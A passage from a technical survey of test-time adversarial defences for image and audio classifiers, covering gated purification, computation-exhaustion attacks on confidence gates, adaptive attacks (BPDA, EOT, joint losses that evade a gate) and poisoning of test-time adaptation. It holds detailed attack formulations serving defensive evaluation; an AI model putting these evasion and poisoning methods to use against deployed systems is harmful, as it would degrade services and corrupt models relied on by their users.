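Adversarial training helped only partly. It raised the score under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32 but lowered the score on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61. Training on DeepSloth images gave better scores (0.74 on clean images and 0.44 under attack), but left the network vulnerable to ordinary attacks.

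*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about confidence gates. It attacks a system in which a small classifier on a local device answers the inputs it is confident about and sends the rest to a larger model in the cloud. Without the attack, an entropy gate sent 44.7% of CIFAR-100 images to the cloud. With a budget of 8/255 and 40 gradient steps, the attack raised this to 100%. Gates based on the highest probability, or on the gap between the two highest, resisted the attack no better.

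They also tested attackers with less knowledge against the gap-based gate. The table gives the percentage of images sent to the cloud.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the small model | 46.3 | 99.9 |
| Random perturbations, seeing only whether an image goes to the cloud | 46.3 | 88.5 |
| One perturbation reused on all images | 45.9 | 78.8 |
| Perturbations computed on a different model | 46.3 | 69.4 |

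The second attacker tries up to 30 perturbations per image, which means sending extra requests unless the attacker does the search beforehand. Gu and colleagues suggest that response times could reveal where an image went, but they didn't test this over a real network.

With full access, the attack needed a budget of only 0.5/255 to send almost every image to the cloud, and at 2/255 or 4/255 five gradient steps were enough. Five steps take about ten passes through the small model, so an attacker might need only a tenth of the defender's computation if the defence's treatment takes 100 passes. But this gate already sent nearly half of all clean images to the cloud, so many others must have been close to its threshold. A gate that selects only 5% would probably require a larger perturbation or more steps, though DeepSloth's rise from 5% to 96% suggests that 8/255 can still be enough.

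Gu and colleagues then simulated the queue for the cloud model, using measured processing times. The cloud could process 36.5 images per second, and the whole system received 50 requests per second. The delay exceeded by only the slowest 1% of ordinary users' cloud requests rose from 165 milliseconds without an attack to 834 when attackers sent 40% of the traffic, and to 1,738 when they sent half. With attackers sending half, the increase ranged from 2.3-fold to 12.8-fold depending on how requests arrived. The attacker needs a far larger share of traffic here than the 4.2% in the earlier example, mainly because the gate saves only about half of the cloud work even without an attack.

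Far larger slowdowns are possible when one input can create many tasks. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacked pipelines in which an object detector passes every object it finds to further models. Changing each colour value by at most 4% made the detector report hundreds of false objects of whichever type took the most computation to process. This increased computation by up to 2,407 times and running time by up to 419 times. Those pipelines used untrained models, but a version with trained models also slowed from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. These slowdowns don't carry over to a purifier that processes each image once with a fixed number of steps.

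### Caps, quotas and refusals

Cleaning images before they reach the gate is unlikely to stop these attacks. Gu and colleagues tried twelve simple transformations, including JPEG compression, blurring filters and random noise. Once attackers accounted for the transformation, at least 99.8% of images went to the cloud again.

A cap on the number of treated inputs is more reliable. If at most 10% of inputs receive the 100-pass treatment, the average can't exceed 11 passes per input. In their survey, Gu and colleagues point out that a hard cap works without having to recognise an attack, which helps here because the attacker may be sending ordinary photographs. But a cap limits only the step it applies to. Capping DGAP's strong purification, for example, would still leave its 6-second probe running on every recording.

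The operator also has to decide what to do with inputs that exceed the cap. Returning the static model's prediction takes no extra computation, since it is already available, but it lets an attacker bypass the defence by using up the cap.

Suppose a service can treat 100 inputs per minute. Honest users send 900, of which the gate selects 45. An attacker sends 10 adversarial images, and the gate correctly selects all of them, so the service treats all 55. Now the attacker adds 500 ambiguous but harmless images. The gate correctly selects these too, but the service can treat only 100 of the 555 selected inputs. If it picks among them at random, it treats only 18%, and about eight of the ten adversarial images go to the static model undefended. If it treats inputs in order of arrival, the attacker can send the ambiguous images first, so that all ten adversarial images go undefended.

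Gu and colleagues use this kind of fallback in their cloud system, where a rejected request receives the small model's answer. They estimate that it lowers accuracy for honest users from 89.7% to 85.5% under attack. That loss may be acceptable when the fallback is only a weaker model, but a defence would fall back on the model that the attacker can fool. *GateDrain* doesn't test whether an attacker can use the fallback to get past a defence, so the argument is based on how the cap works rather than on an experiment.

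Refusing to answer would keep every adversarial image in the example from reaching the static model untreated, but about 37 of the 45 honest users whose images need treatment would get no answer. The attacker can then block specifically the users with difficult images. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they limited the queues between the models in their pipeline. Throughput recovered, but only because the system discarded 96.7% of the detections.

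A less drastic option is to run a version of the defence that uses less compute on every selected input when the system is busy. For instance, R-TPT could switch from 64 views of each image to 16. The reduced defence might not withstand an adaptive attack, but it is safer than none.

Per-user quotas can stop one account from taking all the capacity, but they work only if accounts are hard to obtain. Gu and colleagues allowed each account an average of 0.69 cloud requests per second, with bursts of up to five. When 25 attacking accounts each sent one request per second, the quota reduced the 99th-percentile delay for registered users from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds. When the attackers spread the same number of requests over 250 accounts, the delay was 1,730 milliseconds, almost the same as without a quota.

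Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs avoid the early exits unusually often. This would also have failed in the test with 250 accounts, because only 10% of each attacking account's requests went to the cloud, compared with 46% for honest users. But to keep that percentage so low, the attackers had to send ten times as many requests in total, which an operator could notice.

Adding a shared cap on all unregistered users, along with priority and reserved capacity for registered users, reduced the delay for registered users to 72 milliseconds. But the system then rejected 52.1% of honest unregistered users' cloud requests, compared with 0.8% without any protection. Priority alone gave registered users nearly the same delay, 77 milliseconds, without these rejections, but unregistered users waited several seconds. A service that registers its users can therefore protect most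 of them, while one that is open to anyone has to choose between delaying requests, rejecting them and using the extra computation to treat every input.

Update filters avoid this choice. An input that exceeds a cap on updates still gets its prediction from the same shared model, so it loses no protection. SNAP updates on a fixed schedule, once every few batches, so an attacker can't make it update more often by choosing particular images.

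## Can a harmful input be made to skip the defence?

To cause a wrong prediction, an attacker needs a perturbed input that the gate allows to skip the defence and that still fools the static model. An attacker who wants to increase computation has the opposite aim, which is to make inputs trigger the defence.

Let $c_0(x)$ be the class that the static model predicts for an input, and $c_1(x)$ the class it predicts after treatment. The gate $G(x)$ equals 1 if the defence treats the input and 0 if it doesn't. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack succeeds if some perturbation with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ satisfies

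$$G(x+\delta)=0 \ \text{ and }\ c_0(x+\delta)\neq y, \qquad\text{or}\qquad G(x+\delta)=1 \ \text{ and }\ c_1(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

On the left is an untreated error and on the right a treated error. The attacker needs only one of them, and can pick whichever is easier for each input. Let $e_0$ be the share of inputs with at least one untreated error within the budget, and $e_1$ the share with at least one treated error. The robust accuracy $R$ then lies in the range

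$$1-e_0-e_1 \;\le\; R \;\le\; 1-\max(e_0,e_1).$$

The upper limit holds because an input with either kind of error doesn't count towards robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed $1-e_0$, the share of inputs with no untreated error, however good the treatment is. It equals the lower limit if no input has both kinds of error.

The following percentages are invented. We assume that the attacker defeats the purifier on 40% of inputs, with or without a gate.

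| Set-up | $e_0$ | $e_1$ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input treated | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Gate that is hard to evade | 5 | 40 | 55 to 60 |
| Gate that is easy to evade | 80 | 40 | 0 to 20 |

The purifier is the same in all three rows, but the easily evaded gate gives away at least 40 of its 60 points.

The share of attacks that a gate catches in a test doesn't measure $1-e_0$, because a test usually tries one perturbation per input, whereas an attacker can search through all of them and needs only one that works. A gate that catches 95% of ordinary attacks could still have an $e_0$ of 100%.

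The gates of DGAP, TTC and ReACT-CLIP also add random noise, so they may treat an input on one run and skip it on the next. If a service accepts repeated submissions and uses fresh noise for each, an attacked input that gets through 10% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through at least once in 22 attempts.

### What happens if the attacker controls the gate

If every perturbed input that fools the static model also triggers the gate, $e_0$ is zero and skipping loses no protection. At the other extreme, the attacker can get either decision from the gate without weakening the attack. Robust accuracy is then the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool neither the static model nor the treated pipeline, which is at most the lower of their two separate robust accuracies. Even an excellent purifier therefore gives no protection against this attacker if the static model has no robustness.

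Between these extremes, a gated defence can be more robust than either the purifier or the static model alone. Suppose purifying every image causes 10 out of 100 to be misclassified even without an attack. A gate could pass those 10 to a static model that classifies them correctly.

But the 10 images count towards robust accuracy only if an attacker can't force the defence to purify them. An attacker could perturb one just enough to trigger the gate, and the purifier would then cause it to be misclassified. The slowdown attacks on early-exit networks and cloud systems suggest that a small perturbation is enough to trigger a confidence gate. So the gate helps honest users with these images, but worst-case accuracy may not improve.

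### Confidence gates

To evade a confidence gate, an attacker must make the static model confidently wrong. Ordinary attacks often do this when the model is weak, because they keep going after the label has changed. Three of the nine static models in the 2022 case study had a robust accuracy of zero, so an attacker could fool them on every input tested. The protection left by a confidence gate would then depend on what share of these errors the attacker can make confident. Ma and colleagues' plots of error rate against entropy suggest that the share is large. A confidence gate in front of the score-based purifier, for instance, would put most of its 33.7% robust accuracy at risk.

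Adversarial training limits the damage, because $e_0$ can't exceed the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool the static model. In the case study, the five adversarially trained models had robust accuracies between 49.3% and 66.6%, so $e_0$ would be at most 33% to 51%, depending on the model. It would probably be lower for a confidence gate, because training on attacked images penalises confident mistakes most heavily, but the case study has no figures on this.

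However, the defences added nothing for these models. The designer of a confidence gate therefore seems to face a dilemma, because skipping the defence removes protection that a weak static model needs, while a robust model gains hardly any protection from the defence.

Croce and colleagues' tests of AID-purifier on two other datasets also fit this argument. On CIFAR-100, the purifier lowered robust accuracy from 23.3% to 18.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but the static model was unusually weak there. Standard adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with robust accuracy above 40%, which is better than the weak model with its purifier.

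TTC, the gated counterattack for CLIP, shows a similar pattern. Xing and colleagues added it to three adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP and measured accuracy on attacked images, averaged over 16 datasets.

| Model | Alone | With TTC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.7 | 39.2 | 36.5 |
| FARE | 20.0 | 33.9 | 13.9 |
| TeCoA | 26.5 | 29.1 | 2.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.8 | 30.8 | 2.1 |

The more robust the model already was, the less TTC added, even though these attackers didn't know about the defence. TeCoA and PMG-AFT classified 40.3% and 42.3% of clean images correctly, which left room for about 14 more points, so accuracy ceilings don't fully explain the small gains. Xing and colleagues attribute them to adversarial fine-tuning, which reduces the sensitivity to small pixel changes that the counterattack relies on.

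The argument has weak points, though. The case study covers only five defences on robust static models, none of them a diffusion purifier. A static model may also be robust to one kind of perturbation and weak against another. The adversarially trained classifier in DBLP's tests, for example, did far worse than purification under $\ell_1$ attacks. Purification can improve robustness a lot in that case, and a confidence gate could lose most of the improvement. Finally, the dilemma assumes that an attacker can evade the gate with little loss of attack strength. That is reasonable for a confidence gate, but a gate that measures something else may force the attacker to use a weaker perturbation.

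### How attacks handle a gate

Detectors of adversarial inputs have a poor record against attackers who know about them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten published detectors they examined by changing the attack's loss function. The same methods apply to a gate, because it is a detector that applies the defence to the inputs it flags.

The gate's decision is a step function, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It therefore doesn't indicate how to change an input so that it passes. But most gates compare a continuous score $h(x)$ with a threshold $\eta$, and an attack can use the score instead. If the gate skips inputs with $h(x)\le\eta$, a joint loss has the form

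$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;h(x+\delta)-\eta\big).$$

The first term rewards misclassification by the static model. The second applies a penalty only while the gate would still flag the input, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is too small, the gate flags the input, and if it is too large, the attack gives too little weight to misclassification.

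A failed joint-loss attack is weak evidence that a defence works. AID-purifier uses a detector trained to recognise attacked images, and it changes each input to make the detector's output look clean. Its designers tested it with a joint-loss attack, which targeted a weighted mixture of the classification loss and the detector's output, and found that this did no more damage than an attack that ignored the defence. Croce and colleagues then attacked the complete pipeline and reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% when they reused perturbations computed against the static model.

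They had to get around a common obstacle, which is that an optimisation inside the defence can make its gradient useless or impossible to compute. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) avoids the problem by running the real purifier $P$ in the forward pass and a simpler function in the backward pass. The simpler function is usually the identity, which gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(P(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=P(x)} .$$

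The exact gradient would also contain the purifier's matrix of derivatives. Leaving this matrix out is harmless if a small change to the input produces about the same change in the purified output, but it can point the attack in the wrong direction if the purifier takes many steps.

Attackers can adapt the approximation to the defence. Against the activation-offset defence, Croce and colleagues computed the offsets as usual, then treated them as constants when calculating the gradient. Robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same 20 attack steps, and to 5.6% with a stronger optimiser. Against the self-supervised purifier, they averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the final one. This pushed the whole path towards misclassification and reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%.

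For random defences, attackers use Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If $\omega$ stands for the random numbers in one run, the attack averages the gradients from $k$ runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(f(P_\omega(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(P_{\omega_i}(x)),y\big).$$

The perturbation then has to work for most random draws, not just one. With a small $k$, the average is noisy, so the attack may look weaker than it could be.

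A weak version of these methods can overstate a defence's robustness, as it did for the score-based purifier. The purifier's designers combined EOT with BPDA, using the identity approximation, and measured a robust accuracy of 69.7%. But the purifier consists only of forward passes, so the exact gradient was available. Croce and colleagues used that gradient, with 200 random runs per step, and measured 33.7%. They changed both the gradient and the number of runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the approximation.

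Some attacks don't need the defence's gradient. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on another model, often the static one, and submits the result to the defended system. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, returns the original image if it can't fool the model it is attacking, so when used for transfer it submits many unperturbed images. On the stabilising-layer defence, this gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues submitted high-loss perturbations even if they hadn't fooled the static model, robust accuracy was 52.2%. The same mistake would overstate a gate's robustness even more, because the gate would correctly pass the unperturbed images and the static model would classify them correctly.

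A decision-based attack uses only the predicted labels, so neither a step function nor a missing gradient stops it. But it needs many queries. Croce and colleagues used 10,000 per image to expose the anti-adversary defence. At DGAP's minimum of 6 seconds per recording, 10,000 queries would take about 17 hours.

### The adaptive test of DGAP

DGAP has the most informative adaptive test of a gate. Kayhan and Yan ran the attack through the whole pipeline, trying to raise the final score for being genuine. They used BPDA with the identity approximation, 20 gradient steps and 8 random runs per step. They tested two of their three detectors on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings.

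Most of the attacked recordings evaded the gate, which flagged 33.3% of them on AASIST and 34.2% on RawGAT-ST, compared with 93.0% and 94.4% when the attackers didn't know about the defence. The flag rates for harmless recordings hardly changed, at 5.8% and 4.2%.

The table gives equal error rates in per cent. Each cell contains the rate on clean recordings, the rate under attack and their sum (the combined error). Every defence was tested against an attack on its own pipeline.

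| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 64.2 / 64.2 | 0.8 / 23.3 / 24.2 |
| Rounding to fewer levels (quantisation) | 3.3 / 16.7 / 20.0 | 0.8 / 20.0 / 20.8 |
| Downsampling and upsampling | 0.8 / 25.0 / 25.8 | 2.5 / 21.7 / 24.2 |
| Low-pass filter | 1.7 / 30.0 / 31.7 | 1.7 / 19.2 / 20.8 |
| Band-pass filter | 1.7 / 23.3 / 25.0 | 1.7 / 14.2 / 15.8 |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.8 / 56.7 / 57.5 | 0.8 / 23.3 / 24.2 |
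| Added noise | 8.3 / 26.7 / 35.0 | 1.7 / 20.0 / 21.7 |
| Average over 100 noisy copies | 9.2 / 32.5 / 41.7 | 1.7 / 20.0 / 21.7 |
| DiffPure | 2.5 / 26.7 / 29.2 | 4.2 / 14.2 / 18.3 |
| DGAP | 0.0 / 25.0 / 25.0 | 0.8 / 13.3 / 14.2 |

On RawGAT-ST, DGAP had the lowest combined error, at 14.17% compared with 18.33% for DiffPure. On AASIST, simple quantisation and a band-pass filter both had a lower error than DGAP (20.00% compared with 25.00%). Both take far less computation than a diffusion model.

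DGAP's lead over DiffPure comes mostly from clean recordings. Under attack, it led by 1.7 points on AASIST and 0.8 points on RawGAT-ST. With 120 recordings of each kind, one recording accounts for 0.83 points, so the leads are about two recordings on AASIST and one on RawGAT-ST. A 25% error rate on a sample this size has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the test can't establish which defence is more robust.

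The gate did restrict the attacker somewhat. If the attacker had full control over the gate, DGAP's error under attack on AASIST should have been at least as high as the undefended detector's 64.2%, but it was 25.0%. Kayhan and Yan explain that the perturbation must fool the detector and also survive the probe almost unchanged. This is a fair reading of their results, but it holds only for the attack they ran.

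The equal error rate may also make the system look safer than it is. To calculate it, the evaluator moves the detector's threshold after the attack until the two error rates are equal, which a deployed system can't do. In the earlier tests with attackers who didn't know about DGAP, the $\ell_\infty$ attack got 94.0% of fakes past the undefended AASIST, while the equal error rate was 61.9%. In the adaptive test, about 80 of the 120 attacked fakes reached AASIST unpurified. Kayhan and Yan don't report how many of these AASIST accepted at its original threshold, so we can't calculate $e_0$.

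### Was the attack on DGAP strong enough?

An attack that uses the identity approximation probably can't make a harmful input skip the defence, because the approximation leaves out the gate. The attack uses the gradient of the detector's score $s$ at the recording $v$ if the gate skips it, and at the strongly purified copy if the gate flags it. Neither gradient contains the score gap, which the attacker has to keep below the threshold.

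The attack still evaded the gate most of the time, probably as a side effect. While the gate flags the recording, the attack raises the score of the purified copy. A perturbation that survives strong purification is likely to also survive the lighter probe, so the gap shrinks. Once the gate stops flagging the recording, the attack raises the score of the original, and the gap widens again. This would explain why Kayhan and Yan found the gaps of attacked recordings clustered just below the threshold.

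A joint loss would target the gap directly. With $\hat v$ as the lightly purified copy from the probe, the objective is

$$s(v)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;s(v)-s(\hat v)-\eta\big).$$

While the gate flags the recording, the gradient of this objective is $(1-\lambda)\,\nabla s(v)+\lambda\,\nabla s(\hat v)$, again using the identity approximation for the probe. Following this gradient therefore raises the score of the probe's copy, either along with the original's score or instead of it. Such a test would still approximate the purifier, but it would now account for the gate.

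A joint-loss attack that aims only for an untreated error would also need less computation, because it never has to run the strong purification. The adaptive test ran the pipeline 160 times per recording. At DGAP's speed on AASIST, that takes 16 minutes if the gate never flags the recording and more than two hours if it always does, so the joint-loss attack could take up to eight times as many steps in the same time. Kayhan and Yan kept the adaptive attack small because of its running time and acknowledge that more steps or more random runs might do more damage.

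The RawGAT-ST result also calls for caution because the adaptive attack used 20 steps, while Kayhan and Yan's earlier attack on this detector used 100. The shorter attack raised the undefended detector's error about as much as the longer one had on the larger test set (23.3% and 21.0%), so it wasn't obviously too short for the static model. But an attack that also has to survive random purification is harder to optimise and may need more steps.

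The measured errors are therefore best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. The main finding, that most attacked recordings can evade the gate, doesn't depend on a stronger attack. Kayhan and Yan suggest random probe strengths, several probes or additional consistency checks as remedies. The attacker would have to average more to handle random strengths, and each extra check would add a penalty to the joint loss. Additional probes would also make every harmless recording slower to process.

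### The gates for CLIP

The main results for TTC and ReACT-CLIP are for attackers who know the model but not the defence. Malik and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that CLIP is public while a user's defence may be private. This may be realistic for some users, but a defence that many people download wouldn't stay secret.

Xing and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks can defeat test-time defences, and they write down an objective for attacking TTC. The attacker would maximise the classification loss after the counterattack:

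$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x'+\delta^*(x')),\,y\big),$$

where $\delta^*(x')$ is the counterattack that TTC would compute for the image. As written, this objective aims only at treated errors, because it applies a counterattack to every image and leaves out the gate. It is a sensible test of the treatment, but an attacker may find it easier to avoid the counterattack altogether.

TTC skips images whose features move by at least 20% under random noise. To exploit this, an attacker would need an image that CLIP still misclassifies but whose features move about as much as those of a clean image. TTC's results on CIFAR-10 imply that some ordinary attacks already produce such images. The random noise that TTC leaves in skipped images offers little protection. On its own, it raised average accuracy on attacked images only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

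To get past ReACT-CLIP's gate, the attacker must limit both the extra movement of the features under strong noise and the change in the prediction under a slight distortion. Both signals vary smoothly with the image if the noise and distortion are fixed, so the attacker could include them directly in a joint loss and average over several random draws.

Even the non-adaptive results give a lower bound on $e_0$. The gate missed 6.8% of attacks with a budget of 1/255. Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, and about 5% of these attacks failed to change the label. Between nearly 2% and 6.8% of the attacked images therefore passed the gate and were misclassified, depending on how many of the failed attacks the gate missed. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also use these small perturbations, even though the gate detected 100% of the attacks tested at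 that budget.

More attack steps don't solve this problem if the attack still targets the undefended model. Against 100 steps instead of ten, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy on nine datasets was 59.0% at a budget of 1/255 and 64.3% at 16/255, almost the same as its 64.6% on clean images. A longer attack that doesn't account for the gate may push the image further into the region that the gate detects.

Backdoor as Probe would be the easiest of these gates to include in an attack. Its score is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with no randomness, so a single backward pass gives the exact gradient of both the score and the classification loss. The attacker would add a penalty whenever the score exceeds 1.93. The gate could still restrict the attacker, who would have to change the prediction without moving the activations in the direction that ordinary attacks use. High accuracy on ordinary attacks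 doesn't measure how restrictive this is.

### What a convincing test needs

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of how a non-adaptive test can favour the wrong setting. Its purifier moves each image to a nearby point that is more typical of natural images, according to its generative model. The paper tests three limits on the $\ell_2$ distance the purifier may move an image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with an attack budget of 8/255 and 20 steps.

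| Purification limit | Clean images | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on the full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 48.2 |
| 2.5 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 63.4 |
| 3.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

The setting that looked best against attacks that ignored the purifier was the worst against attacks that took it into account. The thresholds of TTC and ReACT-CLIP could also look better than they are, because they were evaluated using attacks on the undefended model.

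Hoang and colleagues also argue for deterministic white-box attacks, in which the evaluator fixes all the random numbers in the defence and gives them to the attacker, who no longer needs to average over many runs. The paper cites earlier tests in which two forms of diffusion purification scored 16.8% and 5.0% under this attack. The best version, which had extra training, reached 39.2%. It also lists DiffPure at 42.2% under a longer attack that averaged over 20 random runs per step. The implementations differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers seems to come from the attacker not knowing the noise.

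A real attacker rarely knows the random numbers in advance, and Croce and colleagues excluded this knowledge from their threat model, but they recommended fixing the randomness as a test. Fixing it for the contrastive purifier lowered robust accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness contributed little there. For a gate, the same comparison would show whether it detects attacked inputs reliably or mainly benefits from the attacker not knowing which noise it will use. The tester should report both results, because the one with random noise is closer to ordinary use and the one with fixed noise is easier to reproduce.

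Hoang and colleagues describe the deterministic result as a reliable lower bound on accuracy, which is true only if the attack finds the worst perturbation. Their attack uses the identity approximation for a purifier that takes 232 optimisation steps, and Croce and colleagues warn that this approximation can be weak for long optimisations. Increasing the attack from 20 to 200 steps lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 67.9%, on a smaller set of images. The small drop could mean that the defence is robust, but it could also mean that the approximate gradient pointed in a poor direction, which extra steps wouldn't correct.

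To address this, the case study recommends combining several kinds of attack. A tester should transfer perturbations from the static model and from other models, including perturbations that failed on those models. They should use attacks that rely only on scores or labels to confirm that the defended system is more robust than the static model, then run gradient attacks on the complete defence with several losses and restarts. If the gradients fail, the tester should try more than one approximation, and random defences need averaging or fixed random numbers. Finally, the tester should design an attack for the particular defence and check that it does more damage than attacks that ignore the defence.

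Testing a gated defence also requires an attack designed to evade the gate, run with several values of $\lambda$ and enough random runs that more would not change the result. The tester should count an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Croce and colleagues did this for Wu and colleagues' purifier, where it made little difference (61.1% for the better attack and 61.0% for the two together). Combining attacks could matter much more for a gate, since one attack may be good at finding untreated errors and another at finding treated ones.

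Evaluators should report $e_0$ and $e_1$ separately, at the threshold the deployed system would use. If $e_0$ is high, the defence needs a better gate or a more robust static model, and if $e_1$ is high, it needs a better treatment. Evaluators should also run the same attacks against the static model alone and against a version that treats every input, to find out whether the gate or the treatment made the difference. With 1,000 inputs instead of 120, the standard error of a 25% error rate would fall from about 4 percentage points to 1.4, which is enough to detect a difference as large as the one between quantisation and DGAP on AASIST.

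## Can harmful inputs pass selection and corrupt the model?

When a shared model learns from its inputs, an attacker can submit poisoned inputs that make it misclassify another user's clean image. The attacker doesn't care how the model classifies the poisoned inputs, as long as they change it. A filter that chooses which inputs update the model is therefore a security measure, whether or not its designers intended it as one. EATA's designers built their filter to reject unhelpful photographs, not to stop inputs crafted to pass it.

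Users can affect each other through normalisation and learning. Tent and EATA normalise using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so every image changes the results for the others in it. They update the model after predicting on a batch, so what it learns from one user's images affects users in later batches.

Suppose nine benign images produce the activations 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 in one channel. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so normalisation turns an activation of 3 into 1.22. If an attacker adds a tenth image with an activation of 12, the mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to 3.10, so normalisation turns the same activation of 3 into 0.

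### The early attacks and a stricter test

Two groups published attacks on adapting models in 2023. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). Its attacker knows the current parameters and can read the other images in the batch, for example with the help of an insider. The attack treats the victims' predictions as a function of the attacker's images $X_{\text{mal}}$ and optimises those images by projected gradient descent:

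$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*(X_{\text{mal}}\cup X_{\text{honest}}))\big).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the model after it has adapted to the whole batch. The attacker can choose $L_{\text{adv}}$ to give one victim image a particular wrong label or to cause errors on all honest images. The second goal requires knowing the honest images' correct labels. A single update hardly changes the parameters, so in most of the experiments the attacker ignored it when crafting the images and used only the change in normalisation. The attacker then doesn't need to know which adaptation method the model uses.

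On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled 5% of the batch used DIA to make the model give the victim image a chosen wrong label in over 92% of attempts. The main tests did not limit how the attacker's images looked.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with much less knowledge. Its attack, TePA, uses neither the model's parameters nor its answers. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, crafts poisoned images against it, and relies on them to work on the real model too. Ten such images reduced one model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. That model used test-time training, which updates the network on each image by training it to predict how far the system has rotated the image. None of the four adaptation methods in the study has an update filter, so this result doesn't show how well a filter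 would protect the model.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both attacks rely on unrealistic assumptions and may exaggerate the danger.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Sees other users' inputs | When the poison arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | Current parameters | Yes | During adaptation |
| TePA | Substitute trained on similar data | No | Before any honest input |
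| Su and colleagues | Initial parameters | No | During adaptation |

In the stricter setting, the attacker starts with a copy of the published model. After each poisoned batch, the attacker trains the copy to reproduce the class probabilities that the live model returned. The copy then follows the live model as it changes, so the attacker can run the 40 optimisation steps on the copy without sending suspicious repeated queries to the service. The method only works if the service returns probabilities and not just a label.

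The setting restricts what the attacker knows but allows it ample resources. The attacker sends half of all inputs and may change each colour value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255. The poisoned images arrive in separate batches between the honest ones, so they can't directly affect the normalisation of an honest batch. Nearly all the damage must come from what the model learns from the poisoned images, which makes this a good test of update filters.

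### Uncertain poison and confident poison

Su and colleagues designed two attacks with different objectives. The high-entropy attack lowers the probability of the correct class $y$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other $C-1$ classes:

$$L_{\text{high}}(\tilde x) = -\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\ln p_k(\tilde x).$$

Uncertain predictions produce large gradients, and the model can only reinforce a wrong class if the correct one is ruled out. With ten classes, an attack that fully succeeds rules out the correct class and makes the other nine equally likely, so the entropy is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. EATA and SAR should both skip such an input, because their cut-off is 0.92.

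The balanced low-entropy attack makes the model confident in a wrong class $m(y)$:

$$L_{\text{low}}(\tilde x) = -\ln p_{m(y)}(\tilde x).$$

The mapping $m$ sends each class to a different wrong class, which the attacker picks because the model already tends to confuse the two. For example, cats might be mapped to dogs, dogs to horses and horses to deer. If the attacker's images cover all the classes evenly, so do the wrong labels. The predictions then look confident and varied, so they pass EATA's entropy and redundancy tests.

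An attack that aims for the easiest wrong class would push most images into one or two classes, and EATA would soon skip them as repeats. Balanced errors avoid this but are still consistent within each class. Every poisoned cat image pushes the model toward the same mistake, so the gradients don't cancel out as they might with ordinary mistakes.

The poison must also affect images that the attacker has never seen. Su and colleagues therefore penalise the attack if the intermediate features of a poisoned image drift from those of its clean original. They fit a Gaussian distribution to each layer's features for both versions and measure the divergence between the two distributions. If a poisoned image of a cat still has the features of a cat in the early layers, training the model to label it a dog is more likely to change the predictions for unpoisoned images of cats.

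This constraint matters most for the low-entropy attack. When the attack was run without the constraint, EATA's error on honest CIFAR-10-C images was 20.2%, and adding the constraint raised it to 45.2%. The updated copy also mattered. Poison crafted with the constraint on the original model raised the error only to 23.3%. Full access to the live model would have raised it to 52.3%.

The table gives the error on honest images in per cent. CoTTA and ROID are two sturdier adaptation methods.

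| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | High entropy | Low entropy | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | High entropy | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.81 | 43.81 | 43.81 | 46.23 | 46.23 | 46.23 |
| Tent | 19.72 | 73.86 | 54.07 | 60.25 | 92.08 | 73.93 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 29.73 | 45.20 | 32.20 | 37.86 | 47.30 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 24.56 | 26.80 | 31.62 | 56.09 | 43.25 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.54 | 18.12 | 32.13 | 32.50 | 32.81 |
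| ROID | 16.37 | 17.00 | 19.06 | 29.11 | 31.48 | 32.27 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the results fit the design of the attacks. Tent has no filter, and the uncertain inputs damage it most. EATA resists them much better but is more vulnerable to the confident ones, which leave it slightly worse than a model that never adapted. SAR has the same entropy threshold as EATA and no redundancy test, yet its error rises by only 7.9 points under the low-entropy attack. Its sharpness step may explain this, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

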